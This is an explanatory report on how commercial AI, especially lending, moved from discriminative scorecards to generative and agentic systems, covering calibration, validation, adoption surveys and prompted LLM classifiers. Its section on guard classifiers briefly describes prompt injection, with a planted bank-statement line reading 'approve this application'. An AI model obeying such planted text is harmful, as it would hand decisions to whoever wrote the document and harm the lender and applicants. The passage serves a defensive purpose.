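# The move from discriminative models to generative and agentic components in commercial AI systems, and its effect on risk

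## Discriminative, generative and agentic systems, and the controls built for the first

Commercial AI systems long consisted mostly of discriminative models, which take in facts about a case and return a label or a number, such as a spam flag, a fraud score or the probability that a borrower will default. Many systems now also contain generative models, especially large language models, which read documents and write text. In some systems, a language model also acts by calling other software and choosing its next step based on the results. These systems are usually called agentic. One product can contain all of these components, but they fail in different ways, and companies and regulators developed most of their methods for catching failures for discriminative models.

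A lender to small businesses could use a discriminative, generative or agentic system. In the oldest setup, a clerk types figures from the application into a form, and a statistical formula called a scorecard turns them into a probability of default. In a newer one, a language model extracts the figures from bank statements and tax returns, and the same scorecard calculates the probability. In the newest, an agent is told to process the application. It asks for missing documents, checks registers, runs the scorecard, and drafts the decision or sends it.

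### What the words mean

Statisticians distinguished discriminative from generative models long before chatbots existed. A discriminative classifier models p(y | x), the probability of the label y (default or no default) given the input x (the application), or maps directly from input to label. A generative classifier models p(x, y), the joint probability of inputs and labels, and derives p(y | x) with Bayes' rule. With a generative classifier, the lender learns what applications from eventual defaulters and from good payers look like, then works out which group a new application fits better, allowing for how common default is. With a discriminative classifier, the lender learns how the odds of default change with the figures in the application, without modelling what a typical application looks like.

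Discriminative models were long preferred, on the argument that nobody should solve a harder, more general problem on the way to a specific one. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) showed that this holds only with enough data. It compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, which is generative. Logistic regression eventually reaches a lower or equal error, but the number of training examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Naive Bayes can get close to its own error limit with a number that grows only logarithmically. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with transformers, the neural network design behind current language models, trained from scratch on nine text-classification datasets. Among the larger models, the generative versions did better when labelled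 examples were scarce. Among the smallest, only the discriminative version kept improving as data grew. A lender with thousands of past loans and a handful of inputs has easily enough data for the discriminative approach to do better.

Companies use the terms more loosely, and in their documents "generative AI" normally means a large general-purpose model, whatever job it is doing. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of model by how they are trained. A predictive model, the paper's term for a discriminative one, learns a specific task from examples with known answers. A generative model learns by self-supervision, in which developers hide words in ordinary text and the model learns to fill them in, and it isn't trained for any other task. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm,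 Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same boundary for government systems, between models trained directly for the task at hand and models pre-trained on a general objective and then adapted.

The textbook and loose senses of "generative" mostly pick out the same models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that predicting the next word is classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible class. But multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in a document gives a probability for the whole text, so a language model is also a model of the data.

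A discriminative task is often confused with a discriminative component. A language model that is given a loan file and asked whether the business will default, yes or no, is doing a discriminative task but is still a generative component. Wang and colleagues take this view even of a generative model that a company has fine-tuned, meaning trained further, for prediction, because it still relies on a general internal representation that its original builders made without knowing the later use. The lender never saw the data behind that representation, and the model's behaviour may change with the wording of the question. BERT, an older language model from Google, is a borderline case. It learned by self-supervision but does not write fluent text, and with a classification layer on top it can return only labels from a fixed list. Kasa and colleagues count that setup as discriminative, while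 Rystrøm and colleagues list BERT-style models as general-purpose. A lender can measure its errors much as it would a scorecard's, but cannot find out as easily what went into it.

"Agentic" is the least settled of the terms. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority, reports no universally accepted definition and points to the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which collected around ten. A usable one comes from *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). An agentic system there is built on a language model and:

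- receives a high-level goal from a person;
- breaks it into sub-tasks;
- acts by calling tools, other agents or outside software;
- observes the results and updates its plan;
- repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition, with people checking far less often than the system acts.

A model that answers once is not agentic, and neither is one that reasons at length without interacting with anything outside its own text. A pipeline in which a language model always extracts the figures and a scorecard always scores them is not agentic either, because engineers chose the order of the steps in advance.

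Loose vocabulary causes practical problems. When the U.S. Treasury introduced a lexicon of AI terms for finance in 2026, it partly blamed inconsistent terminology for the difficulty of overseeing AI at financial institutions. Imprecision is also common in research. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 much-cited papers on AI in government and found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support.

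### A scorecard, worked by hand

Logistic regression is still the default classifier in credit scoring, according to *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026). Suppose the lender's version uses annual income and outstanding debt, both in units of $100,000, and the number of late payments in the past two years. The weights below are invented, but the form is standard:

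z = −2.0 − 0.8 × income + 0.5 × debt + 0.6 × late payments

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first line adds up the evidence. The second, the logistic function, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A bakery applies with an income of $150,000, debts of $120,000 and two late payments. Its total is −2.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = −1.4, which gives a default probability of 0.198, or about 20%.

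Anyone can trace that number back to the inputs. Each late payment adds 0.6 to z, which multiplies the odds of default by about 1.8 whatever the other figures are. With three late payments the bakery would score 31%, and with one, 12%. In practice, scorecards usually also sort each input into bins and replace the raw value with the bin's "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the ratio between the bin's share of all good payers and its share of all defaulters. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) credits this encoding, together with a penalty on large weights, with preserving the input-by-input breakdown that regulators expect to audit. *AI-BAAM* (2025) applies the same form to small Malaysian firms, using inputs from application forms and bank-statement transactions.

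The lender needs a cut-off to turn the probability into a decision. The usual textbook cut-off is 0.5, which here would mean lending to a business with a 45% chance of default. A sensible cut-off depends on what the errors cost. If a repaid loan earns the lender $10,000 and a default loses it $30,000, lending breaks even at a default probability of 10,000 / (10,000 + 30,000), or 25%. The bakery's probability is below that, so it gets its loan. *CredWise* (2026), an experimental framework for credit-risk assessment, uses a similar cut-off of 0.23.

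### Counting the errors

To find out how well the scorecard works, the lender runs it on 1,000 past loans that played no part in fitting the weights. It made these loans before it had a scorecard, so it knows how every one of them ended. A table of predictions against outcomes, the confusion matrix, might look like this:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 25% or more (decline) | 60 true positives | 90 false positives |
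| Scored below 25% (approve) | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

The scorecard is right in 870 cases, an accuracy of 87%. A rule that approved everyone would be right in 900. Accuracy misleads when one outcome is rare, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend two other measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really were bad, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of bad cases that the model caught, here 60 of 100. Despite its lower accuracy, the scorecard yields $6.9 million on these loans, compared with $6.0 million for approving everyone.

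Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a cut-off of 15% flags another 100 businesses, of which 20 defaulted, recall rises to 80%, precision falls to 32%, and the yield drops to $6.7 million, because the additional loans the lender rejects make money on average. No cut-off removes both errors, and choosing between them is a business judgement, and also a legal one when the errors fall more heavily on some groups of applicants than on others.

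This arithmetic is reliable only if the model is calibrated, so that among businesses scored at 20%, about 20 in every 100 default. A model can rank applicants well and still be poorly calibrated. If a calibrated model's scores were all halved, the order of applicants would stay the same, but a cut-off of 25% would let through businesses whose real risk is close to 50%. For the bakery, a true risk of 20% means an expected gain of about $2,000, and a true risk of 30% means an expected loss of the same size. *CredWise* therefore passes its model's raw output through a separate calibration step and evaluates that step on its own. A common summary measure, which *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) uses for loans, is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. This score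 also improves with better ranking, so comparing predicted and actual default rates band by band is often a clearer check of calibration. Better classification does not guarantee better calibration. In the experiments of Kasa and colleagues, calibration stayed flat or got worse as models grew.

Calibration also degrades over time. Suppose interest rates rise and the same debts become harder to carry, so that of every 100 businesses scored at 20%, 30 now default. The unchanged formula now underestimates their risk. This problem, called drift, can come from a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, as here, or from a change in who applies, for instance after the lender starts advertising to restaurants. If the formula still ranks businesses correctly, the repair may be small. Raising the constant from −2.0 to about −1.46 makes predictions match outcomes again for businesses that scored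 around 20%. It also raises the bakery's score to 30%, so the lender would now refuse its application instead of approving it.

### Validation, and what makes it work

Banks have turned these checks into a routine called validation. People independent enough to object examine a model before its first use and keep examining it afterwards. US bank regulators codified the practice, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides it into three components.

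Conceptual soundness concerns a model's design, which covers the assumptions, the choice of data, the construction and the developers' own tests. A validator of the lender's scorecard would check whether each weight has a plausible sign, whether a third late payment matters as much as the first, and whether the businesses whose loans were used to set the weights resemble those now applying.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, as the confusion matrix and the calibration check do. This is difficult for a lender because, once the scorecard is in use, the businesses it flags get no loan. The lender can't learn which of them would have repaid, so it can't identify the false positives. Defaults among businesses that do get loans take months or years to appear.

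In ongoing monitoring, the bank watches for drift caused by new products, new clients or a different market. When performance strays too far from expectations, the bank adjusts or recalibrates the model, or builds another.

The routine works as well as it does because predictive models are easy to evaluate. Wang and colleagues give three reasons for this. The evaluation has an obvious target, because the model has one task and evaluators can measure how well it performs. It has a bounded scope, because evaluators can define which inputs the model will receive and what it is for. It is also reproducible, meaning that different evaluators with the same inputs, outputs and metrics get the same results. The scorecard meets all three conditions. Its target is default, its scope is three numbers, and anyone who enters the bakery's figures gets 0.198. Wang and colleagues argue that generative systems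 lose these properties because their training gives them no particular task to be tested on. This is most clearly true of a base model as the provider supplies it. If a lender gives the model one narrow job, such as reading the total debt off a balance sheet, the evaluation has a target again because the job has right answers. However, how the model does that job can still vary with the prompt and any later fine-tuning.

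Many discriminative models are much more opaque than a scorecard, so they are an imperfect baseline for judging newer systems. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression to score families for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can read its coefficients. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that had learned from ten years of résumés to mark down applications mentioning women's colleges or women's sports. Rystrøm and colleagues, who discuss both cases, note that no single rule in the Amazon model contained the bias. Auditors have to work from the behaviour of a model like that.

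Other failures came from the choice of what to predict. Wang and colleagues warn that predictive models are very sensitive to the exact task they are trained on, and that some failed because that task differed slightly from the intended use. They cite, for example, a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted costs reasonably well. The Federal Reserve's guidance also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

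The lender could make this mistake with an ordinary scorecard. Records of past approvals are complete and available immediately, while records of default are incomplete and slow to arrive, so a developer in a hurry might train the scorecard on approvals. Tests on held-out applications would have a clear target, a bounded scope and reproducible results, and they might well show excellent accuracy. But the scorecard would reproduce the loan officers' decisions, including their errors.

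## How far companies have moved, and the arrangements they now use

How common models like the lender's scorecard still are depends on whether one counts companies or systems, and recent figures for finance cover both. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026), counts companies. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Centre surveyed 628 organisations, of which 352 were financial firms and the rest AI vendors and regulators. Of the financial firms, 75% were using classical machine learning, 71% generative AI and 52% agentic AI. "Classical machine learning" here means models that learn from past cases with known outcomes, such as fraud scores. The category is close to "discriminative", but it also includes forecasting and anomaly detection. All three figures include pilots. The 52% for agentic AI is made up of 29% that were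 piloting it and 23% that had gone further.

These percentages are probably too high. Firms volunteered for the survey, many of them through partner networks or LinkedIn, and the Centre warns that those more engaged with AI may have been more likely to answer. Firms also assessed themselves, and the answers probably often came from people who promote AI within the firm. Small firms make up a large share of the sample (37% have 50 employees or fewer). Each firm counts once per technology, however much of it the firm has, so a bank with 200 scorecards and one chatbot on trial adds one to the classical column and one to the generative column.

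The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, have also counted AI systems. Their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) received responses from 118 firms. Foundation models, the general-purpose models that include large language models, made up 17% of the AI uses those firms listed. Gradient boosting, a discriminative method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before, made up 32%. The Bank of England published the next edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Generative AI accounted for 56% of the AI systems reported in it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

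The rise from 17% to 56% in two years is large enough to hold up despite considerable measurement error. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions. Of the 196 firms that replied in 2026, only 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed findings come from them. The terms also changed, from "foundation models" to "generative AI" and from "use cases" to "systems". Ten respondents reported 43% of all the systems, so the 56% depends heavily on a few large institutions, whereas the Cambridge percentages weight a bank and a ten-person start-up equally.

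Estimates of agent use vary more. In the UK survey, 80% of full respondents had deployed agents. Hong Kong's securities regulator asked 20 large institutions in July and August 2026 and found 30% using agentic AI and 25% piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. Some of that gap may be real, but some probably comes from people using the word "agent" loosely. What firms let their agents do is more informative. Lewis Silkin reports that only 2% of the UK respondents had agents with broad autonomy, and that most agents recommended an action that a person then decided on and carried out. Even with planned deployments included, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The lender's agent would therefore be unusual if it sent the decision itself instead of drafting it for a person.

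Outside finance, language models are already more common than the older kind of AI. In June 2026, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models, and 12% used machine learning to process data. The Next Web noted from the same data that the average adopter used 1.6 kinds of AI, up from 1.4. The UK government's 2025 *AI Adoption Research* found that 85% of businesses using AI used it to process or generate text, and 7% had agentic AI. Because adopters use so few kinds of AI, a language model is probably the first AI many of them have had, rather than a replacement for an older model such as a scorecard.

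### Six arrangements

A firm that reports "using generative AI" may have put a language model in any of several places, alone or beside a classifier. The main arrangements are these:

| Arrangement | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as the classifier | Text about a case, with instructions | A label or score |
| Extractor feeding a classifier | Documents | Structured fields, then a score |
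| Classifier whose result a language model explains | A case's figures and its score | A written explanation |
| Text generator with document retrieval | A question | An answer based on stored documents |
| Agentic pipeline | A goal | A series of actions and their result |
| Classifier that guards a generative system | Text on its way into or out of a language model | Pass, block or refer to a person |

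A language model used as the classifier takes the least work to set up. Someone writes an instruction, such as "read this message and say whether the customer may be in financial difficulty", and the model returns a label. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports a commercial case that the FCA presented as good practice in October 2026. The firm keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability, and its chatbot uses the list to flag customers who may need help from a human adviser. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA also warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerability without testing and safeguards.

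A language model used as an extractor reads the bakery's tax return and bank statements and fills in the scorecard's three fields. The scorecard then calculates the risk, returning the same 20% as when a clerk typed in the figures. A language model can also come after the scorecard. It uses the 20% and the three inputs to write a paragraph telling the loan officer or the applicant, for instance, that the late payments raised the estimated risk and the income lowered it.

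It is hard to tell how many firms run these two hybrids, because surveys sort AI by business purpose. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 79% of firms were at least piloting AI for process automation, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. A lender whose extractor feeds a scorecard could report it as process automation, credit risk modelling, or both. Better evidence that combinations are common comes from the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum co-chaired by officials of the Bank of England and the FCA. At its workshop on generative AI, members recognised that most use cases involve several interconnected models and components, and noted that models can be updated independently of one another.

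A text generator with document retrieval uses a company's own files to answer questions. In the usual design, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the language model together with the question. The lender could answer "what does it cost to repay early?" from its loan terms without training a model on them, and when the terms change it only has to replace the document. Morgan Stanley has offered its financial advisers such an assistant since 2023, built on an OpenAI model and the bank's research library. Retrieval is an obvious fit for customer support, which was the most common customer-facing use in the Cambridge survey, at 74% of firms.

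An agentic pipeline can take a different route for each application. If the bakery's tax return lacks a page, the agent might write to the owner, wait for the reply and run the extraction again. If the file is complete, the agent might go straight to the company register. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) describes real-time agentic fraud detection running in live contact centres, although techUK is a trade association with an interest in presenting such systems as finished products. HK01 reports that the large Hong Kong institutions use agents mostly to look up data, draft text, write software and run operational workflows, and also for some trading-related activities. Of those institutions, 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems, which is necessary for an agent to do more than write text.

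In the remaining arrangement, a discriminative model screens what goes into or comes out of a generative one. A classifier scores each message before it reaches the lender's chatbot, or each reply before it reaches the customer, and software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft has sold since 2023, scores text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Other screens check for prompt injection, which is text in a document that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a line in a bank statement that reads "approve this application".

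Companies can nest these arrangements. The lender's agent could call an extractor, pass the fields to the scorecard and have a language model explain the score, while a guard screens incoming documents. One loan application would then go through four of the six arrangements, though a survey might well count them as one system.

### Why firms switch, and why many keep their classifiers

The most obvious attraction of a language model is that it can use text. The scorecard takes three numbers, so it can't use a letter from the bakery's owner explaining that both late payments fell in the month a flood closed the shop. A language model can read that letter, as well as one about a divorce or a supplier's bankruptcy, without anyone having planned for it.

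A language model also works without labelled examples. The lender needed past loans to fit its scorecard, but the model can start sorting complaints by subject as soon as someone writes down the categories. The lender still needs labelled cases to check the sorting, but usually far fewer than for training. With 200 complaints that staff have sorted by hand, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is precise enough to decide whether to continue.

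The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that generative AI spread fast partly because vendors sell it in packages that need little or no engineering, whereas a classical model needs a team to build it. Its other figures fit that explanation, with 63% of the financial firms running internal workflows built on external foundation models and 53% spending less than $100,000 a year on AI.

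A classifier, however, is cheap and fast per case, which matters more as volume grows. Suppose a card company screens 100 million payments a day. If each call to a language model cost a tenth of a cent, the bill would be $100,000 a day, or about $36 million a year, and each call would have to finish in the short time a shopper will wait at the till. Gradient boosting on ordinary servers can do this work for a small fraction of that cost. The cost per case hardly matters for the small-business lender, because a thousand applications at ten cents each cost only $100.

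The lender should care much more about accuracy than about the cost of calling the language model. If the model wrongly flagged as many good payers as the scorecard on the 1,000 past loans, but caught 50 defaulters instead of the scorecard's 60, the yield would be $6.6 million instead of $6.9 million. The $300,000 difference is 3,000 times the cost of the calls.

A language model would probably do worse than the scorecard on such data, because the scorecard's weights are fitted to the lender's own defaults and a general-purpose model working from a prompt has seen none of them. The comparison by Kasa and colleagues is only partly relevant, because it used text instead of tables and trained its models from scratch instead of prompting a commercial one. The expectation still needs to be tested by running both models on the same held-out loans. Firms' choices by 2024 are consistent with it,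 since gradient boosting was by far the most common type of model in the Bank of England survey, with transformers a distant second at 10% of uses. But those choices are weak evidence about the models of 2026, and firms also keep old systems for reasons other than performance.

One of those reasons is that switching means validating again, under less favourable conditions. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium noted that generative systems are often classed as high risk under the Bank of England's model risk principles for banks, which limits how far a firm can reduce controls for a modest use. Firms also understand the systems they buy less well than those they build. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Otherwise, they mostly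 depended on vendors' assurances and contracts.

### Added or replaced

Many firms use both classical machine learning and generative AI, so generative components have not fully replaced discriminative ones. In the Cambridge figures, the shares of firms using each add up to 146%, so at least 46% must use both, assuming the same firms answered both questions. The overlap could be as high as 71%. Among banks and other traditional institutions, 73% use classical machine learning and 75% use generative AI, so at least 48% use both.

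The 75% figure combines supervised learning, the technique behind most scorecards, with unsupervised learning, reinforcement learning and time-series methods. Where the same report lists these methods separately, more firms reported using generative and agentic AI than supervised learning. That comparison may understate the use of supervised learning, because a firm can easily overlook one of the narrower categories, particularly if it buys its fraud score from a vendor and has never asked how the vendor made it.

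Firms could still be replacing older systems, since a bank that retires nine of its ten classifiers still counts as a user of classical machine learning. The UK shares of systems are a better test of this, although the older kinds' share can fall while their number grows. If 17 of every 100 AI uses in 2024 were foundation models, 83 were other kinds. If those other kinds made up 44% of uses in 2026 and their number had not changed, the total would have grown to 83 / 0.44, or about 189. The number of older systems therefore fell only if the total grew by less than about 89%.

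The firms in the 2024 survey expected their median number of AI uses to rise from 9 to 21 in three years. At that pace, the 100 uses would have become about 176 after two years. Generative uses would have grown almost sixfold to 99, while other uses would have fallen 7% to 77. These estimates are rough because they combine a median, a forecast, and two samples of different firms using different labels, so the 7% decline could easily be zero or a small increase. The conclusion that retired classifiers account for no more than half of the new generative systems is more likely to hold. For them to account for more than half, the total would have to have grown by less than about 27% in two years, which would be surprising when firms expected much faster growth and agents became common.

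The uses firms have found for the new systems also suggest that they are adding them alongside older models rather than replacing those models. In 2024, foundation models' share of AI uses was highest in legal departments (29%) and human resources (28%), where much of the work is reading and writing. Firms rated 71% of foundation-model uses as low in materiality, meaning their impact on the business, compared with 62% of all AI uses. In the 2026 survey, about 31% of reported deployments were in operations and IT, far from the credit and insurance decisions that older models typically support. In such work, a language model mostly takes over something a person did. The lender's extractor, for example, replaces the clerk who typed in the figures, and the lender still uses its scorecard.

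Companies are most likely to have replaced older models outright where those models classified text, such as by sorting emails by department or complaints by subject. Each classifier needed its own labelled examples and had to be retrained whenever the categories changed, whereas a language model can handle new categories with a revised instruction.

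## Using a language model as the classifier

Suppose the lender receives 10,000 customer messages a month and wants each to reach the right team. Most concern repayment dates, documents or the website. About 5% come from owners who are struggling to pay, and a specialist should see those quickly. The lender could train a text classifier to sort the messages, or it could give a language model its written sorting policy.

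### From policy to label

To train a classifier, policy staff write guidelines, annotators apply them to thousands of old messages, and engineers fit a model to the resulting labels. A prompted language model needs only the guidelines. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), who study content moderation at Spotify, describe this approach in *Policy-as-Prompt*. The policy text goes into the model's instructions, and the model applies it to each new item. In its instructions, the lender might define "hardship" as any report of trouble making a payment, "repayment" as questions about amounts and dates, and "other" as everything else, and ask for a one-word answer.

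The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare the calculation to logistic regression, the method behind the lender's scorecard. The scorecard weighs three inputs that someone chose. The language model weighs thousands of features that it computes from the text. It then turns the scores z into probabilities with the softmax formula, which extends the logistic function to many possible outcomes:

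P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Say the bakery's owner writes, "The oven has broken. Can we move the March payment?" If "hardship" scores 2.0, "repayment" 1.4 and "other" −1.0, and all other tokens score far lower, their probabilities are 63%, 34% and 3%. The model outputs "hardship", and ordinary software reads the word and forwards the message to the specialists. The software also needs a rule for model replies that aren't on the list. Palla and colleagues avoided such replies with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that doesn't belong to an allowed category.

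A trained classifier learns what "hardship" means from thousands of examples, so a few labelling errors do little harm. With a prompted language model, the lender has to define the term fully in a few sentences, and can find out how the model applies them only by checking its labels.

### What the lender gains

The main advantage is that the policy can be changed faster. If the lender decides that a mention of serious illness should count as hardship, someone adds a sentence to the prompt, and nobody has to relabel old messages. OpenAI moderates content this way with an internal model, Safety Reasoner, which lets it update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

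A prompt can also cover categories that are too rare to train on. If only 20 customers have ever reported fraud by a business partner, the lender can't train a good classifier on their messages, but it can define the category in a prompt and use the 20 messages as a rough test.

It is less clear whether language models are better on difficult cases. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open version of the company's tool. The 120b version labelled 46.3% of items correctly, against 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking. These figures understate accuracy on a single policy, because an item counted as correct only if the model was right under every one of several policies. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only 47%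 of the time. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and suggested training one for more complex risks. Language models seem to have the advantage where there are few labels, and those cases aren't always the difficult ones.

The reasoning model is slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content to send to it. This keeps the cost down, but any case the smaller classifiers miss never reaches the better model.

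Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that the speed of a policy change still depends on how long it takes to write, evaluate and try out the new prompt. The lender therefore still has to test the change, even though it doesn't have to retrain the model.

### A label without a score

The scorecard gave the bakery a default probability of 20%, and the lender could choose any cut-off. The message sorter returns only a label, such as "hardship", so the lender has no threshold to lower if too many struggling customers end up with the wrong team. The lender can add "if in doubt, answer hardship" to the prompt, but it has to run another test to find out how many more messages this sends to the specialists.

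A deployer can get a substitute score by reading the probability of the label's token (here 63%), asking the model to state its confidence as a number, or asking the same question several times and counting how often each label comes back. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating these scores as interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

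*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares methods of estimating confidence on four text-classification datasets, using Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The table gives the averages. "Ranking" is the chance that a correct label gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Gap" is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. "Cost" is relative to asking for the label alone.

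| Signal | Ranking | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0× |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Share of four repeated answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Stated confidence, weighted by token probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |

None of these would satisfy someone used to a scorecard. The random numbers, which are useless for picking out the errors, had the smallest gap, probably because the model's own signals ran too high. Newer models may do better, but a deployer would have to measure that on its own messages.

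Stated confidence is also coarse, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. On a dataset of film-review sentences, the model used only eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of sentences for a person to check left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next possible threshold raised accuracy above 98% but set aside 39.7% of sentences. At the lender, the same jump would give staff about 1,600 more messages to read each month, for a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

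The last row of the table shows the remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose, which weights each digit the model could have written by the probability the model assigned to it. If a model writes "95" after giving 9 a probability of 70% and 8 a probability of 30% in the first position, and was certain of the 5, the weighted confidence is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5 = 92. This method produced hundreds of distinct values, and a threshold that set aside 28.1% of the film sentences was enough for 98% accuracy.

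However, the remedy needs token probabilities, and not every provider supplies them. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude among the services that don't. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recorded them from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, so availability seems to depend on the model and can end when the provider retires that model.

Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five small open models had already given and measured the probability of each answer again in different contexts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the bare-question average was below the model's accuracy in 18, and the original-prompt average was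 above it in all 20. In 8 of the 20, changing the context also changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. Most of the effect of context came from the instruction. The lender's new sentence about illness could therefore change what a token probability of 63% means, even for messages unrelated to illness.

The lender can partly fix this by recalibrating. If a sample shows that labels with a stated confidence of 95% are right 88% of the time, it can treat 95% as 88%. But if 5,000 messages share that value, the staff still won't know which 600 are wrong.

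### Small changes of wording

Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's wording affects classification accuracy. They took 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed on a music platform and moderators had labeled, and had GPT-4o-mini sort them into categories such as hate and self-harm. They rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning nearly constant. The model was most accurate with a version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a long-winded one. Adding facts and examples to the policy, however, raised accuracy on average, though unevenly across categories.

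Two of the rewrites are more worrying because they gave different labels to some of the same requests despite having almost the same accuracy. One changed only the punctuation and the other tightened the phrasing. Their accuracies were 78.90% and 78.97%, a difference well within chance. Part of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, but overall accuracy would not have revealed it whatever the cause. A lender that made similar edits to its prompt and checked only overall accuracy could route some customers differently without noticing.

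Instructions the lender didn't write can also affect the labels. Neumann and colleagues describe a stack of prompts in which the provider's instructions take priority over the deployer's. The lender's policy works like another instruction in that stack, so a conflict with a higher-priority instruction could change a label for reasons that don't appear in the lender's own text.

### Different answers to the same message

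A language model usually picks its next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is by dividing every score before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, the bakery's message gets the label "hardship" 63% of the time. At 0.5, the figure rises to 77%. At zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, which should make the label repeatable.

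On shared servers, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, even with random sampling turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) starts its explanation with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

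A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch to use its chips efficiently. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the software divides up the additions. The lender's message can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight, although the same batch processed twice would give identical results. A hosted service may also send successive requests to different chips, which adds more variation.

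Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

Output has far less room to vary between runs when the model writes a one-word label than when it writes a biography. The variation matters mainly when two labels are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities repeatedly on four open models and found sizeable variation between 0.1 and 0.9, but very little near 0 or 1. A message that the model scores at 51% for "hardship" could therefore get a different label on another run, while a score of 99% makes that very unlikely. Models that write out their reasoning before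 the label are probably more exposed to this variation, since an early difference can change the argument that follows.

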